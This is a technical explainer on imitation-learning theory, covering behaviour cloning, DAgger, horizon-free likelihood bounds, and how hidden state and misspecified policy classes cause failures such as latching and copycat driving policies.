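# Full observability and a known policy class: two assumptions of imitation-learning theory and what happens without them

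## How imitation learning is modelled, and the guarantee it gives

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the learner, learns to act by copying an expert, which can be a person or another program. Researchers use it when a task is easy to demonstrate but hard to specify. For example, few people could write a scoring rule for good driving that covers merging, potholes and unsteady cyclists, but millions can drive while a computer records them. Engineers have used imitation learning for cars, helicopters, robot arms and games. Training a language model to predict the next word of human text is also imitation learning.

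Imitation-learning theory studies how close the learner comes to the expert and how many demonstrations that takes. The standard results assume that the learner sees everything the expert acted on, and that it starts with a manageable set of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. Both assumptions are easy to miss because they usually appear in the definitions, before the theorems.

### A car learning from a driver

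Around 1990, Pomerleau's ALVINN system steered a van with a small neural network that turned a 30-by-32-pixel camera image into a steering command. According to a University of Washington lecture, the network was trained on about five minutes of human driving for each type of road.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, model a task like driving as a Markov decision process, as is usual. One drive is an episode of H decisions, and H is called the horizon. A ten-minute drive with ten steering decisions a second has a horizon of 6,000. At each step the world is in some state and the driver takes an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. This is the "Markov" condition, and it is demanding because the state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as whether the road is wet.

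A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and these probabilities may change from step to step. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in the same state at the same step, and stochastic otherwise. The expert has a policy π*, and the learner must produce its own policy, π̂, from n recorded episodes.

Every step also carries a reward, and the total over an episode is between 0 and a number R. If only safe arrival counts, R can be 1 however long the drive, but if each step can earn up to 1, R is as large as H. The learner sees what the driver did but never observes the rewards. Theorists measure its success by its regret to the expert, J(π*) − J(π̂), where J is the expected total reward of a policy. The expert need not be good, so a learner that faithfully copies a bad driver has zero regret.

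### Cloning, and how small errors grow

The simplest way to use the record is behaviour cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy to pairs of states and the expert's actions in them. In its most basic form, the learner searches a policy class Π, fixed in advance, for the policy that disagrees least often with the recorded actions. Behaviour cloning is an offline method because the learner does not drive or query the expert during training.

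Supervised learning can guarantee few mistakes only in situations like those in the record, and the record contains only situations that the expert got into. This becomes a problem when the clone drives. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so one small misjudgement by the clone puts the car closer to the kerb than the driver ever was. The clone has no examples of that situation, which makes another misjudgement more likely.

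Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on this loss. If the clone errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step is worth at most 1, then the clone's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most H²ε. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short explanation of the square. The first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If the car never recovers, it loses the reward from step t onward, which is at most H−t+1. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most H²ε, and never more than H.

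With an error rate of one in a thousand, that sum is about 4.9 for an episode of 100 steps and 18.8 for an episode of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. If the prediction at each step had no effect on the next step, the expected number of mistakes would only double, from 0.1 to 0.2.

Ross and Bagnell also built a three-state example in which the loss grows with the square of the horizon, so the bound is tight. But they assumed a policy with error rate ε and did not show whether cloning would ever produce one. Rajaraman and colleagues found that, on the same example, cloning from a single demonstration reproduces the expert's reward exactly.

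### Asking the expert along the way

One remedy is to ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches through its own actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In the first round, the expert drives and the learner fits a policy to the recorded data, as in cloning. In the second round, the learner drives, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner adds these labelled states to the data from the first round and fits a new policy to the whole dataset. Later rounds repeat the second, and at the end the learner keeps whichever policy does best in validation. If the learner drifts near the kerb, the dataset will now include the expert's instruction to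 steer back.

Whether DAgger improves on cloning depends on how much reward a single mistake can lose. The recoverability parameter, μ, is the most expected reward that one wrong action in any state can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a car that drifts a little on an empty road, μ is small, because a good driver is back in the lane within seconds. On a mountain road without a barrier, μ may be as large as all the reward left in the episode. Ross and colleagues showed that, after enough rounds, DAgger's loss is at most about μHε, where ε is the error rate of the best policy in Π on the states gathered during training. This bound grows in proportion to H if μ stays constant as drives get longer, but if μ is itself of order H, the bound is quadratic in H again, no better than the bound for cloning.

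An expert also has to be available throughout training to answer the questions, and human experts find this job awkward. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that constant switching between the robot's actions and the person's makes the system oscillate, so people struggle to give useful corrections. It also describes a variant, HG-DAgger, that lets the person decide when to step in.

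For years, researchers commonly took these results to mean that the loss of offline learning grows as H², and that interaction can reduce this to H wherever mistakes are recoverable. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the square is unavoidable in one setting. If the expert may follow an unrelated rule in every state and at every step, no learner can achieve a worst-case loss better than proportional to H²/n, even if it can query the expert as it goes. But this class of policies is enormous, and its size grows with the horizon, so the result does not settle what happens when the expert follows the same rules throughout, like a driver who uses one set of habits for the whole trip.

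### Likelihood of whole episodes

Foster and colleagues answered that question by using the logarithmic loss to score candidate policies in cloning. If a candidate gave probability p to the action the expert took, its loss on that action is log(1/p), with natural logarithms throughout. The loss is 0.7 when p is 1/2, 4.6 when p is 1/100, and infinite when p is zero. The learner adds up these losses over all steps of all episodes and picks the policy in Π with the smallest total. Language models train on the same loss, with the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action.

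The probability of a complete episode under a given policy is the probability of the starting state multiplied, for each step, by the probability that the policy takes the recorded action in the recorded state and by the probability that the world then moves to the next recorded state. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The policy's terms, with the sign reversed, are exactly the logarithmic loss. The other terms depend on the recorded states and actions but not on the policy, so they drop out when candidate policies are compared. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), a later paper on noisy expert feedback, takes the same step in reverse and adds the transition probabilities to the sum, where they have no effect.

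So a learner that scores actions one at a time is doing maximum likelihood estimation over whole episodes. It picks the policy under which the entire record is most probable, without using a model of how cars or roads behave.

How far can the winner be from the expert? The right yardstick is the squared Hellinger distance between two probability distributions P and Q, here distributions over complete episodes:

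D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(o) − √Q(o))²,

where the sum runs over every possible episode o. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no episode in common. (Some authors put a factor of one half in front.) Foster and colleagues show that if the expert's policy belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ the winner satisfies

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. H does not appear in it.

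The proof uses the square root of the ratio between the probability a candidate gives an episode and the probability the expert's policy gives it. The average of this quantity over the expert's own episodes is exactly 1 − D²/2. The n demonstrations are independent, so the average for the whole record is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, this also bounds the chance that the candidate gives the record at least as high a probability as the expert's policy does. These chances add up to less than δ over all candidates whose squared distance D² exceeds 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. The winner always gives the record at least as high a probability as the expert's policy does, because the expert's policy is one of the candidates. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the winner's squared distance from the expert is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

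The horizon does not appear in the guarantee because each episode counts as one draw. Longer drives make each data point longer, but the number of data points is still n.

Suppose that picking out one policy in the class takes 1,000 bits, as it does when each policy assigns "brake" or "don't brake" to each of 1,000 states and every such assignment is in the class. Then log |Π| is 693. With δ = 0.01, log(1/δ) adds 4.6, and with 100,000 demonstrations the squared distance is at most 2 × 697.8 / 100,000, or about 0.014 out of a maximum of 2. Cutting the failure chance from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the bound only from 0.0140 to 0.0141.

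The bound grows with the size of the policy class. If the driver can use a separate rule at each of 1,000 steps, specifying a policy takes a million bits and the bound rises to 13.9, which is uninformative because the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 2. The bound can therefore still depend on the horizon through the size of the class, which makes the theorem consistent with the lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues. For classes with infinitely many policies, such as neural networks with real-valued weights, a count of meaningfully different policies replaces |Π|. If a fixed number of parameters describes the class, the bound then depends on the horizon only through a logarithm.

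### From distance to lost reward

A small distance between the clone's and the expert's distributions over episodes limits the loss in reward, because reward is a function of the episode. The probabilities that the two distributions give to any event differ by at most D, the square root of the squared distance. In the example, D is about 0.12, so the probability of a crash, or of a safe arrival, differs between the clone and the expert by at most about 12 percentage points. Since the total reward lies between 0 and R, the expected loss is at most about 0.12R.

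Foster and colleagues prove a better bound for a deterministic expert, with loss at most 4R times the squared distance, or 0.056R in the example. Their argument explains what happens to compounding errors. First, the clone drives while the expert records, without intervening, what it would have done at every moment. The episode is spoilt if the two differ even once, which happens with probability ρ. Then the expert drives and the clone records what it would have done.

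The probability ρ is the same whether the expert or the clone is driving. An unspoilt episode is one in which both chose every action taken, so its probability is a product of the same factors in either case. The demonstrations come from the expert's driving, but the clone's reward comes from its own. The older analysis introduced a factor of H in moving from one to the other, and counting spoilt episodes avoids that factor.

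The clone and the expert earn the same reward unless the episode is spoilt, and a spoilt episode loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most Rρ. A deterministic expert never produces a spoilt episode, so each one adds its full probability under the clone to the squared Hellinger distance. The squared distance is therefore at least ρ, which bounds the expected loss by R times the squared distance, without needing the theorem's factor of four.

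Ross and Bagnell's bound remains true. If each step is worth up to 1, a clone that errs at rate ε per step may make a mistake in up to a fraction Hε of its episodes and lose up to H in each, which gives H²ε. The older analysis bounded the error rate per step by log|Π|/n and then multiplied by H twice. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in an episode by a multiple of log|Π|/n, which removes one factor of H. In the example, with a horizon of 1,000, the older bound is about seven times R, up to a constant factor, although no policy can lose more than R. For a fixed class, the new bound does not depend on the horizon if only the outcome counts, and grows in proportion to it if every step counts. The paper's experiments with simulated walking and an Atari game show the same pattern.

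This changes the case for DAgger. Foster and colleagues also give a task with just two candidate policies and easily recoverable mistakes (μ = 1) in which every learner, interactive or offline, loses at least on the order of H/n. So interaction cannot improve on cloning in every case. It still helps when the policy has separate parameters for each step, because μ then replaces R in the bound. They suggest that the gains practitioners report from DAgger come from something the theory leaves out, such as an expert outside Π.

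Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee is weaker for experts who act partly at random. The bound on the squared distance still applies, but the loss of reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, as in the 0.12R above. A driver who overtakes half the time is hard to tell from one who overtakes 52 per cent of the time, and only more data will separate them. If every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H², even when Π contains only two policies and the learner can question the expert.

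The other restriction concerns actions on a continuous scale. If the expert turns the wheel by exactly 12 degrees and the clone by 12.01, the two never take the same action. Every episode then counts as a mismatch, and the Hellinger distance is at its maximum although the cars drive almost identically. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) reports that, as a result, the logarithmic loss does not work for a deterministic expert with continuous actions under deterministic transitions. Continuous actions can also make the clone itself perform badly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which the clone's loss grows exponentially with the horizon, even though its error on the expert's own states is about as small as the data allow. The horizon-free guarantee is most useful when actions come from a list,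 such as words, button presses or a fixed set of steering angles.

### Where the proof needs its assumptions

The proof first uses full observability to cancel the transition probabilities. They cancel because the expert's policy and every candidate policy act on the same recorded state, and that state and the action together determine the probabilities of what happens next. Swapping seats also requires the driver and passenger to see the same road. If the driver brakes on hearing a siren but the recorder has only a camera, the record shows braking for no visible reason. The probability that an ambulance then crosses depends on what the driver heard as well as on the image and the braking, so the product no longer separates into policy factors and transition factors as the proof requires.

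The second place is the step in the likelihood argument which says that the policy chosen by maximum likelihood makes the record at least as probable as the expert's policy π* does. This holds because π* is in Π, the class from which maximum likelihood chooses. If π* is not in Π, the step no longer follows. Maximum likelihood still returns a policy, but the argument no longer connects that policy to the expert's.

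## What the two assumptions say, and how they depend on each other

Full observability combines three claims: the record contains everything the expert acted on, the learner sees the same things when deployed as in training, and the record includes the expert's actions. Theorems tend to assume all three by using a single symbol for the state throughout, but any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

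### What the learner sees

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a learner that trains on drone footage of a highway. The footage shows each car's position and speed and how its driver accelerates. The drivers were also watching the tail lights of the car in front, which the drone does not record. The learner has the expert's actions and will use the same positions and speeds to make its own decisions, but it lacks some of the information the expert acted on.

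A simulator can produce a complete record, but a policy trained on it may be unusable outside the simulator. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies a common training method in which an expert program acts on the exact state of a simulated world. The learner can also read that state during training, but a robot in a real building has only its cameras and other sensors. A policy that needs the exact position of every object will lack that input there, however well it copied the expert in simulation.

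Sometimes the record leaves out the actions. A video of a car, for example, shows where it went but not how the driver moved the pedals. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) works with this kind of data because actions can be hard or impossible to observe. Behaviour cloning cannot learn from such data because it has no actions to fit.

### What the learner knows about the expert's policy

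Assuming a known policy class also amounts to three claims: the class contains the expert's policy, it is small enough to learn from the available data, and the learner has it before training starts. Foster and colleagues state only the first as a formal assumption, which they call realizability. Their bound depends on the size of the class through the term log |Π|, and their phrase "user-specified policy class" implies that the learner has the class before training.

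A small, known policy class can exclude the expert even when the learner sees everything. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) assumes that a particular family of simple policies can approximate the expert's. The paper acknowledges that this rules out some Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies where no player gains by changing strategy alone. The algorithm would still run on data from such players, but its guarantee would no longer apply. Physical differences between the expert and the learner can also put the expert outside the class. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note that a humanoid robot cannot reproduce every human movement, and that wear makes even two robots of the same model behave differently.

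Making the class enormous is an easy way to include the expert. ALVINN's camera image had 960 pixels, so even if each were only black or white, there would be about 10^289 possible images. The class of all rules that assign "left" or "right" to each image contains every driver who steers by the image alone. But specifying one of these rules takes one bit per image, so no conceivable number of demonstrations would make the bound useful.

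Having the class in advance matters because every expert belongs to a class that contains only the expert's own policy. That class has a log |Π| of zero, but specifying it requires already knowing the policy. A list of possible classes is often good enough. If the learner knows only that the expert belongs to one of a million classes of equal size, it can pool them. This adds at most 13.8 to log |Π|, which is small compared with the 693 in the earlier example with 1,000 states. The problem is harder when nobody can write the list, as with a surgeon whose judgement may follow a fairly short rule that no one has managed to state.

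### A game with a hidden bit

The two assumptions are linked. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) notes that much of the field implicitly assumes that the learner and the expert have the same state information. If they do, a flexible enough model can represent the expert. A small game shows what goes wrong if they don't.

A fair coin flip decides whether the red or the blue button is correct for all ten steps. Each correct press earns one point. The expert sees the coin and earns 10. The learner does not see the coin but finds out after each press whether it was correct.

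The learner's best policy is to guess on the first press and then follow the feedback, because it has no information about the coin before that press. It gets the first press right half the time and the other nine right every time, so it earns 9.5 on average.

Now suppose the learner clones the expert. Every recorded episode consists of ten red presses or ten blue ones, all marked "correct". One rule that fits the record is to choose the first button at random and then repeat the last press. This rule has the lowest possible logarithmic loss, because it predicts every press after the first with certainty, and no rule can do better than even odds on the first. But when the learner plays the game, a wrong first guess leads to ten wrong presses. It earns 10 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 5. A policy that ignores history also earns 5 on average, because each of its presses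 is correct with probability one half.

The rule worth 9.5 points, which repeats after "correct" and switches after "wrong", fits the record exactly as well. The two rules behave differently only after "wrong", and the expert never presses a wrong button. Unlimited demonstrations would leave them tied. (Swamy and colleagues study a noisy version in which cloning can fall into repetition even without a tie.)

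### Three gaps

It helps to divide the learner's loss into three parts:

- The **information gap** is the expert's expected reward minus that of the best policy that uses only what the learner sees, including the whole history.
- The **class gap** is the expected reward of that policy minus that of the best policy in Π.
- The **learning gap** is the expected reward of the best policy in Π minus that of the policy actually learned.

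The intermediate terms cancel, so the gaps add up to the total loss, J(π*) − J(π̂). In the button game they are:

| Learner | Information gap | Class gap | Learning gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class without history | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Class with history; repeats its last press | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Class with history; switches after "wrong" | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two learners lose the same amount for different reasons. Adding memory would make a better policy available to the first. The second already has memory but needs some experience of what to do after a mistake. Neither change would recover the last half point, because that requires observing the coin.

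The information gap is negative if the expert plays badly enough. An expert who saw the coin and always pressed the wrong button would earn 0, which is 9.5 less than the best policy earns without seeing the coin.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues divide the loss differently, into optimisation error, finite-sample error and misspecification error, which they define as the irreducible error when the expert's policy is outside the class. The 4.5 points lost by the repeating learner do not fit well into any of these categories, because the learner has minimised its loss perfectly, more demonstrations would not help, and its class contains a rule that would recover the points.

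In some tasks, most of the difficulty comes from the expert knowing things the learner can't observe. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compares experts for a patient-scheduling task, including one that knows which patients will arrive later. That expert almost never turns away a top-priority patient, even though most of these patients arrive late in the episode. The learned policy has to decide without this knowledge, and the review concludes that the mismatch lowers its performance however well it learns.

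Zhang and colleagues reduce the tail-light problem to a single decision in which the expert always earns 1 and the clone earns 0.5 on average. The clone brakes and accelerates as often as the expert in every situation that the drone can distinguish, so everything visible has the same distribution for both. Their rewards differ because the reward also depends on the tail light. In this example, the entire loss is an information gap, since no policy based on positions and speeds does better than 0.5. The example also shows that a small Hellinger distance between visible episodes limits the loss only if the reward doesn't depend on anything hidden.

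### Why a perfect memory does not restore realizability

The usual advice for incomplete observations is to add memory. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), which assumes full observability for simplicity, suggests giving the learner its recent observations or a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. Suppose we take this advice to its limit and let Π contain every function of the history. The learner sees its whole history, so the history looks like a fully observed state. The record determines p(a | h), the probability that the expert takes action a after history h. This probability is a function of the history, so it belongs to Π, and realizability seems to hold again.

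But p(a | h) may not be the expert's policy. As Yu (2026) explains in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, if the expert used private information, p(a | h) only describes which actions followed which histories in the record. In the button game, following p(a | h) means choosing at random and then repeating that choice, which is not how the expert acted.

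The difference shows up in the probabilities of whole episodes. Let c be the hidden context, here the coin, with probability p(c). The expert chooses action a_t with probability π*(a_t | h_t, c), and the next observation has probability T(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, c). Swamy and colleagues compare the expert's and the learner's episodes in this way. Adding up over the contexts that the learner cannot see gives

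expert: Σ_c p(c) ∏_t π*(a_t | h_t, c) T(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, c)

learner: ∏_t π(a_t | h_t) × Σ_c p(c) ∏_t T(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t, c).

The learner's policy does not depend on the context c, so its factors come out of the sum. The expert's factors must stay inside because the context affects both the expert's actions and what happens next.

The same history can predict different next observations depending on who acted. The expert presses red only when red is correct, so its press is evidence about the coin, and the next response is certain to be "correct". If the learner pressed red, the response is "correct" half the time, because the learner's press is not evidence about the coin.

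This rules out every possible policy for the learner. Whatever it does with its memory, half of its episodes start with a wrong press, and none of the expert's do. That alone puts the squared Hellinger distance between their visible episodes at

(1 − √½)² + (√½)² ≈ 0.586

or more. The repeating rule and the switching rule both sit at exactly this distance, although one earns 5 points and the other 9.5. With only these two candidates, 100,000 demonstrations and a failure chance of one in a hundred, the guarantee for a realizable expert would have promised a distance of at most about 0.0001.

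The maximum-likelihood proof still shows that the clone would be close to the expert in an imaginary world where each observation arrives with the probability it had after the same history in the expert's record. In that world the repeating rule always receives the response "correct" and matches the expert exactly, but in the real game the responses depend on the coin.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a one-step version with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize. A model trained on the expert's record chooses a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true chance is one half. They conclude that the model should treat its own past actions as interventions, meaning choices imposed from outside that carry no evidence about hidden facts. If the model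 learns only from the expert's record, neither more data nor a more expressive model removes the error.

So "the class contains the expert" can mean two things. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a problem well-specified for cloning if some policy in the class produces the expert's distribution over whole trajectories. Under full observability, this condition holds whenever the class contains the expert's policy. With hidden state, it can fail even if the class contains p(a | h), the target of cloning. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes a practical case from robot learning, a realizability problem in which situations that look the same to the student need different actions from the teacher.

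The policy-class assumption depends on full observability more than the reverse. If part of the state is hidden from the learner, the expert's policy may be outside every class the learner could use. But the learner can still observe the full state when its class leaves out the expert's policy, as when a worn robot can see everything but can't make the expert's movement.

Adding memory also makes the class larger. In a task with two actions and two possible responses at each step, where any response can follow any action, a learner can face 349,525 different histories over ten decisions. For the class of all rules that assign one action to each history, log |Π| is about 242,000. With 100,000 demonstrations, the bound on the squared distance is 4.8, although the squared distance can never exceed 2. A class that covers every use of memory may therefore be far too large to learn from.

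### When hidden state is harmless

The problem disappears if the expert's choices depend only on the history that the learner shares. Then π*(a_t | h_t, c) is the same for every c, so its factors come out of the sum. The learner can then match the expert's episodes exactly by using the same policy, even if much of the world stays hidden. Control theorists rely on the same fact. *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves that, given the observations and actions so far, the probabilities of the hidden states do not depend on the strategy that chose the actions.

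Yu calls this condition behaviour sufficiency and shows that exact cloning then reproduces the expert's full distribution over trajectories. The condition is slightly stronger than it sounds because it also has to exclude unseen influences that affect both the action and the outcome, as Zhang and colleagues do in proving a similar result for a single decision. For example, a gust of wind might turn the steering wheel in the driver's hands and also push the car sideways. This would violate the condition even though the driver knows no more about the wind than the learner does.

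A hidden fact therefore matters only if the expert used it. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm carrying an object whose mass could take up to 512 values. The mass changed how the arm moved but never which action the expert chose. The learned policies succeeded in 91 to 99 per cent of trials while their memory held at most 0.04 bits about the mass during the grasp. In another task, the robot saw two cues early on, one showing which side to grasp and the other where to put the object. Memory was the right remedy here because the learner had seen everything the expert used. It only had to remember two bits before the grasp, one bit after it and none once the object was in place.

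Li and colleagues assume that the history determines the expert's behaviour at every step, which excludes private information. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026), a method that treats demonstrations as a library of behaviour to continue from, makes a similar assumption about the expert's next action. It adds that the library may not cover every history the learner gets into. Both points matter in the button game, where the history identifies the expert's next press at each of the ten steps except the first. That exception is enough to take the learner into histories that start with "wrong", which the record never contains, and the repeating rule loses half its points as a result.

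## Hidden facts that the learner could work out over time

In the button game the coin stays hidden for only one press, because the first reply reveals it. Many hidden facts likewise stay the same for a whole episode and affect what the learner sees. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose sensors miss a stop sign. At first nothing in the data suggests stopping, but if all the surrounding cars slow down for a few moments, that is good evidence of a sign.

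Swamy and colleagues model such tasks as contextual Markov decision processes. Each episode has a context c, which is drawn from a distribution p(c) at the start and stays fixed until the end. The context can affect both the rewards and which state comes next. The expert sees c and follows π*(a | s, c), while the learner has only the history h_t = (s_1, a_1, …, s_t). Because c stays fixed, the learner can accumulate evidence about it from step to step, which it could not do for a tail light that flickers on briefly and leaves no trace.

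In a long episode of this kind, the information gap per step should be small, because a learner that uses its history well lacks the hidden facts only at the start. However, cloning may not produce such a learner.

### Taking one's own actions for the expert's

The simplest test is a bandit, a row of K arms like those of slot machines, of which one is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which arm is correct, but with probability ε_exp it pulls one of the others at random. Each pull returns a reply, "correct" or "wrong", which is false with probability ε_obs. The learner sees these replies but never its rewards.

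This is the button game with more buttons and with noise. In the original game, more than one rule fit the demonstrations equally well. Here the expert sometimes makes mistakes, so in some episodes "wrong" follows a pull. Unlimited demonstrations therefore single out one best-fitting rule, but that rule can still be a bad one.

The task comes from Ortega and colleagues, whose expert pulled the best of five arms 60 per cent of the time. They compared two ways of using the same probability model to choose actions and showed three runs of twenty pulls for each. In one run of the clone-like version, the learner pulled arm 3, then arm 4, then arm 3 eighteen times in a row, although arm 1 was the best. Another run mostly stuck to arm 2, and only the third settled on arm 1. In the other version, which treated past pulls as interventions, all three runs had moved almost entirely to arm 1 by the last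 five pulls. In the clone-like version, the learner repeats its own past actions because it reads them as the expert's. Ortega and colleagues call the failure self-delusion, and Swamy and colleagues call the resulting behaviour latching.

The two versions differ by one factor in a formula. A learner with a perfect model of the record mixes the expert's policies for the different contexts, weighting each by how probable that context is given the history:

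π(a_t | h_t) = Σ_c p(c | h_t) π*(a_t | s_t, c).

As in the button game, the expert's actions are evidence about the context and the learner's own are not. Cloning fits the policy that counts every past action as evidence:

offline: p(c | h_t) ∝ p(c) ∏_{i<t} π*(a_i | s_i, c) T(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c).

The correct weights for a learner that is acting leave out the choice of actions and keep only their consequences:

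interactive: p(c | h_t) ∝ p(c) ∏_{i<t} T(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, c).

Take five arms, an expert error of 0.1 and a reply noise of 0.2. The learner pulls arm 3 and the reply is "wrong".

| | If arm 3 is correct | If one particular other arm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the expert pulls arm 3 | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| Chance of the reply "wrong" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.02 |

There are four other arms, so the offline formula gives arm 3 a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 4 × 0.02), or 69 per cent. The interactive formula leaves out the first row and gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 4 × 0.8), or 6 per cent. Before the pull, the probability was 20 per cent. The failed pull more than tripled the probability that the clone assigns to arm 3. The clone now has a 63 per cent chance of pulling that arm again, compared with 8 per cent for the interactive learner.

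The figure of 69 per cent is correct for predicting the expert, because an expert who pulls arm 3 probably has a reason, and the reply may be false. The mistake is to apply the same inference to a pull that the learner made at random. Repetition makes it worse, because each further pull of that arm answered by "wrong" multiplies the odds on arm 3 against any single rival by nine.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen in a language model. The model is asked about a research paper whose author it cannot identify, and it guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so once the guess is part of the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

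### Why a little more noise can ruin the clone

Swamy and colleagues ran both formulas on five-armed bandits across a grid of values for the two noise levels, with 2,000 pulls per episode and 100 trials per setting. The interactive learner matched the expert in every setting except those where ε_obs was exactly one half, when the replies carry no information. The offline learner matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp border between them. When it failed, it kept pulling its first arm indefinitely and was right in about one episode in five.

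Under the offline formula, each pull multiplies the odds on the pulled arm, against any single rival, by (1 − ε_exp)(K − 1)/ε_exp, which is 36 in the example. A reply of "wrong" divides those odds by (1 − ε_obs)/ε_obs, which is 4. As long as the first factor is larger, a learner stuck on a wrong arm becomes surer of it on average. If the second is larger, the replies eventually move the learner off that arm. With an expert error of 0.1, the two factors are equal when ε_obs is 1/37, or about 2.7 per cent. A clone can therefore find the correct arm when 2 per cent of replies are false, but stay on a wrong one for ever when 4 per cent are. The border between these outcomes is sharp because, over thousands of pulls, even a slight average drift determines whether the clone leaves the wrong arm.

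The clone can tolerate more false replies when the expert makes more mistakes. If the expert errs 40 per cent of the time, a pull multiplies the odds by only 6, and the clone can tolerate up to about 14 per cent false replies. In the bandit of Ortega and colleagues, a quarter of replies were misleading, which is enough to make the clone latch. Swamy and colleagues observed the same trend and connected it to a known condition for cloning to succeed, that the learner's episodes are not too improbable under the expert. If the expert never errs, the clone treats every pull as proof, and no number of replies can outweigh it.

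These learners applied the formulas exactly, so they show what a perfect clone would do. Douglas and colleagues found the same delusion in a small trained transformer. Their padlock has 15 switches. The correct positions of ten never change, while those of the other five are random in each game and known only to the expert, who always opens the lock. After training on the expert's games, the model flipped some of the last five switches and predicted far too confidently that the lock was open. The researchers then retrained it on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures and without asking the expert anything. Their measure of delusion, the divergence between the model's predictions and the true probabilities, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Retraining made the model less overconfident but barely improved its search, as the rate at which it found the correct code rose only from 16.3 to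 17.1 per cent.

### Cars that never move off

Engineers encountered repetition well before Ortega and colleagues explained it in this way. Swamy and colleagues list reports of driving systems that kept repeating the same steering (2006), braking (2017 and 2018) and acceleration (2019). The last of these, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), describes an "inertia problem", in which the car stops and never starts again. The problem became more common with more training data. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that pressing the accelerator harder makes the car stall less often but hit other cars more often.

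Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. Suppose the expert waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A rule that repeats the previous action predicts the expert's action correctly at every moment except the one when the expert starts moving. But if the same rule controls the car, the car never moves. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) notes that the loss is low even on demonstrations held back from training, so ordinary checks miss the fault. To detect it, Wen and colleagues measured how well a policy's previous nine actions predicted its next one. In all six of their simulated robot tasks, the clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's.

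Copying and latching look alike but can have different causes. At the traffic light, the learner sees the signal, so a perfect clone would drive off at green. An imperfect learner may copy its previous action instead, because that rule is easy to learn and almost always right in the recorded demonstrations. In the bandit, even a perfect clone repeats its actions. Better training can therefore fix the copying at the traffic light without changing the repetition in the bandit.

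Most offline remedies address the first problem. Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the learner's internal summary of its observations, and penalise the learner when that network succeeds. To preserve useful information, they also give the second network the current action and penalise the learner only for what the summary adds about the previous action. In a walking task, this raised the learner's reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert.

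Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, use a simpler method. Copying the previous action gives a lower training error than a good policy whenever the expert changes action less often than the good policy makes errors on the recorded data. So they train a small model to predict actions from past actions alone, then give extra weight to the moments where it fails, such as when the light turns green. They tested this on the busiest roads in the CARLA driving simulator, with and without giving the learner the car's speed. The figures are percentages of trips completed.

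| Learner | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| With history | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| With history and extra weight on changes | 43.4 | 36.8 |
| DAgger, 120,000 expert queries | 35.2 | 28.3 |

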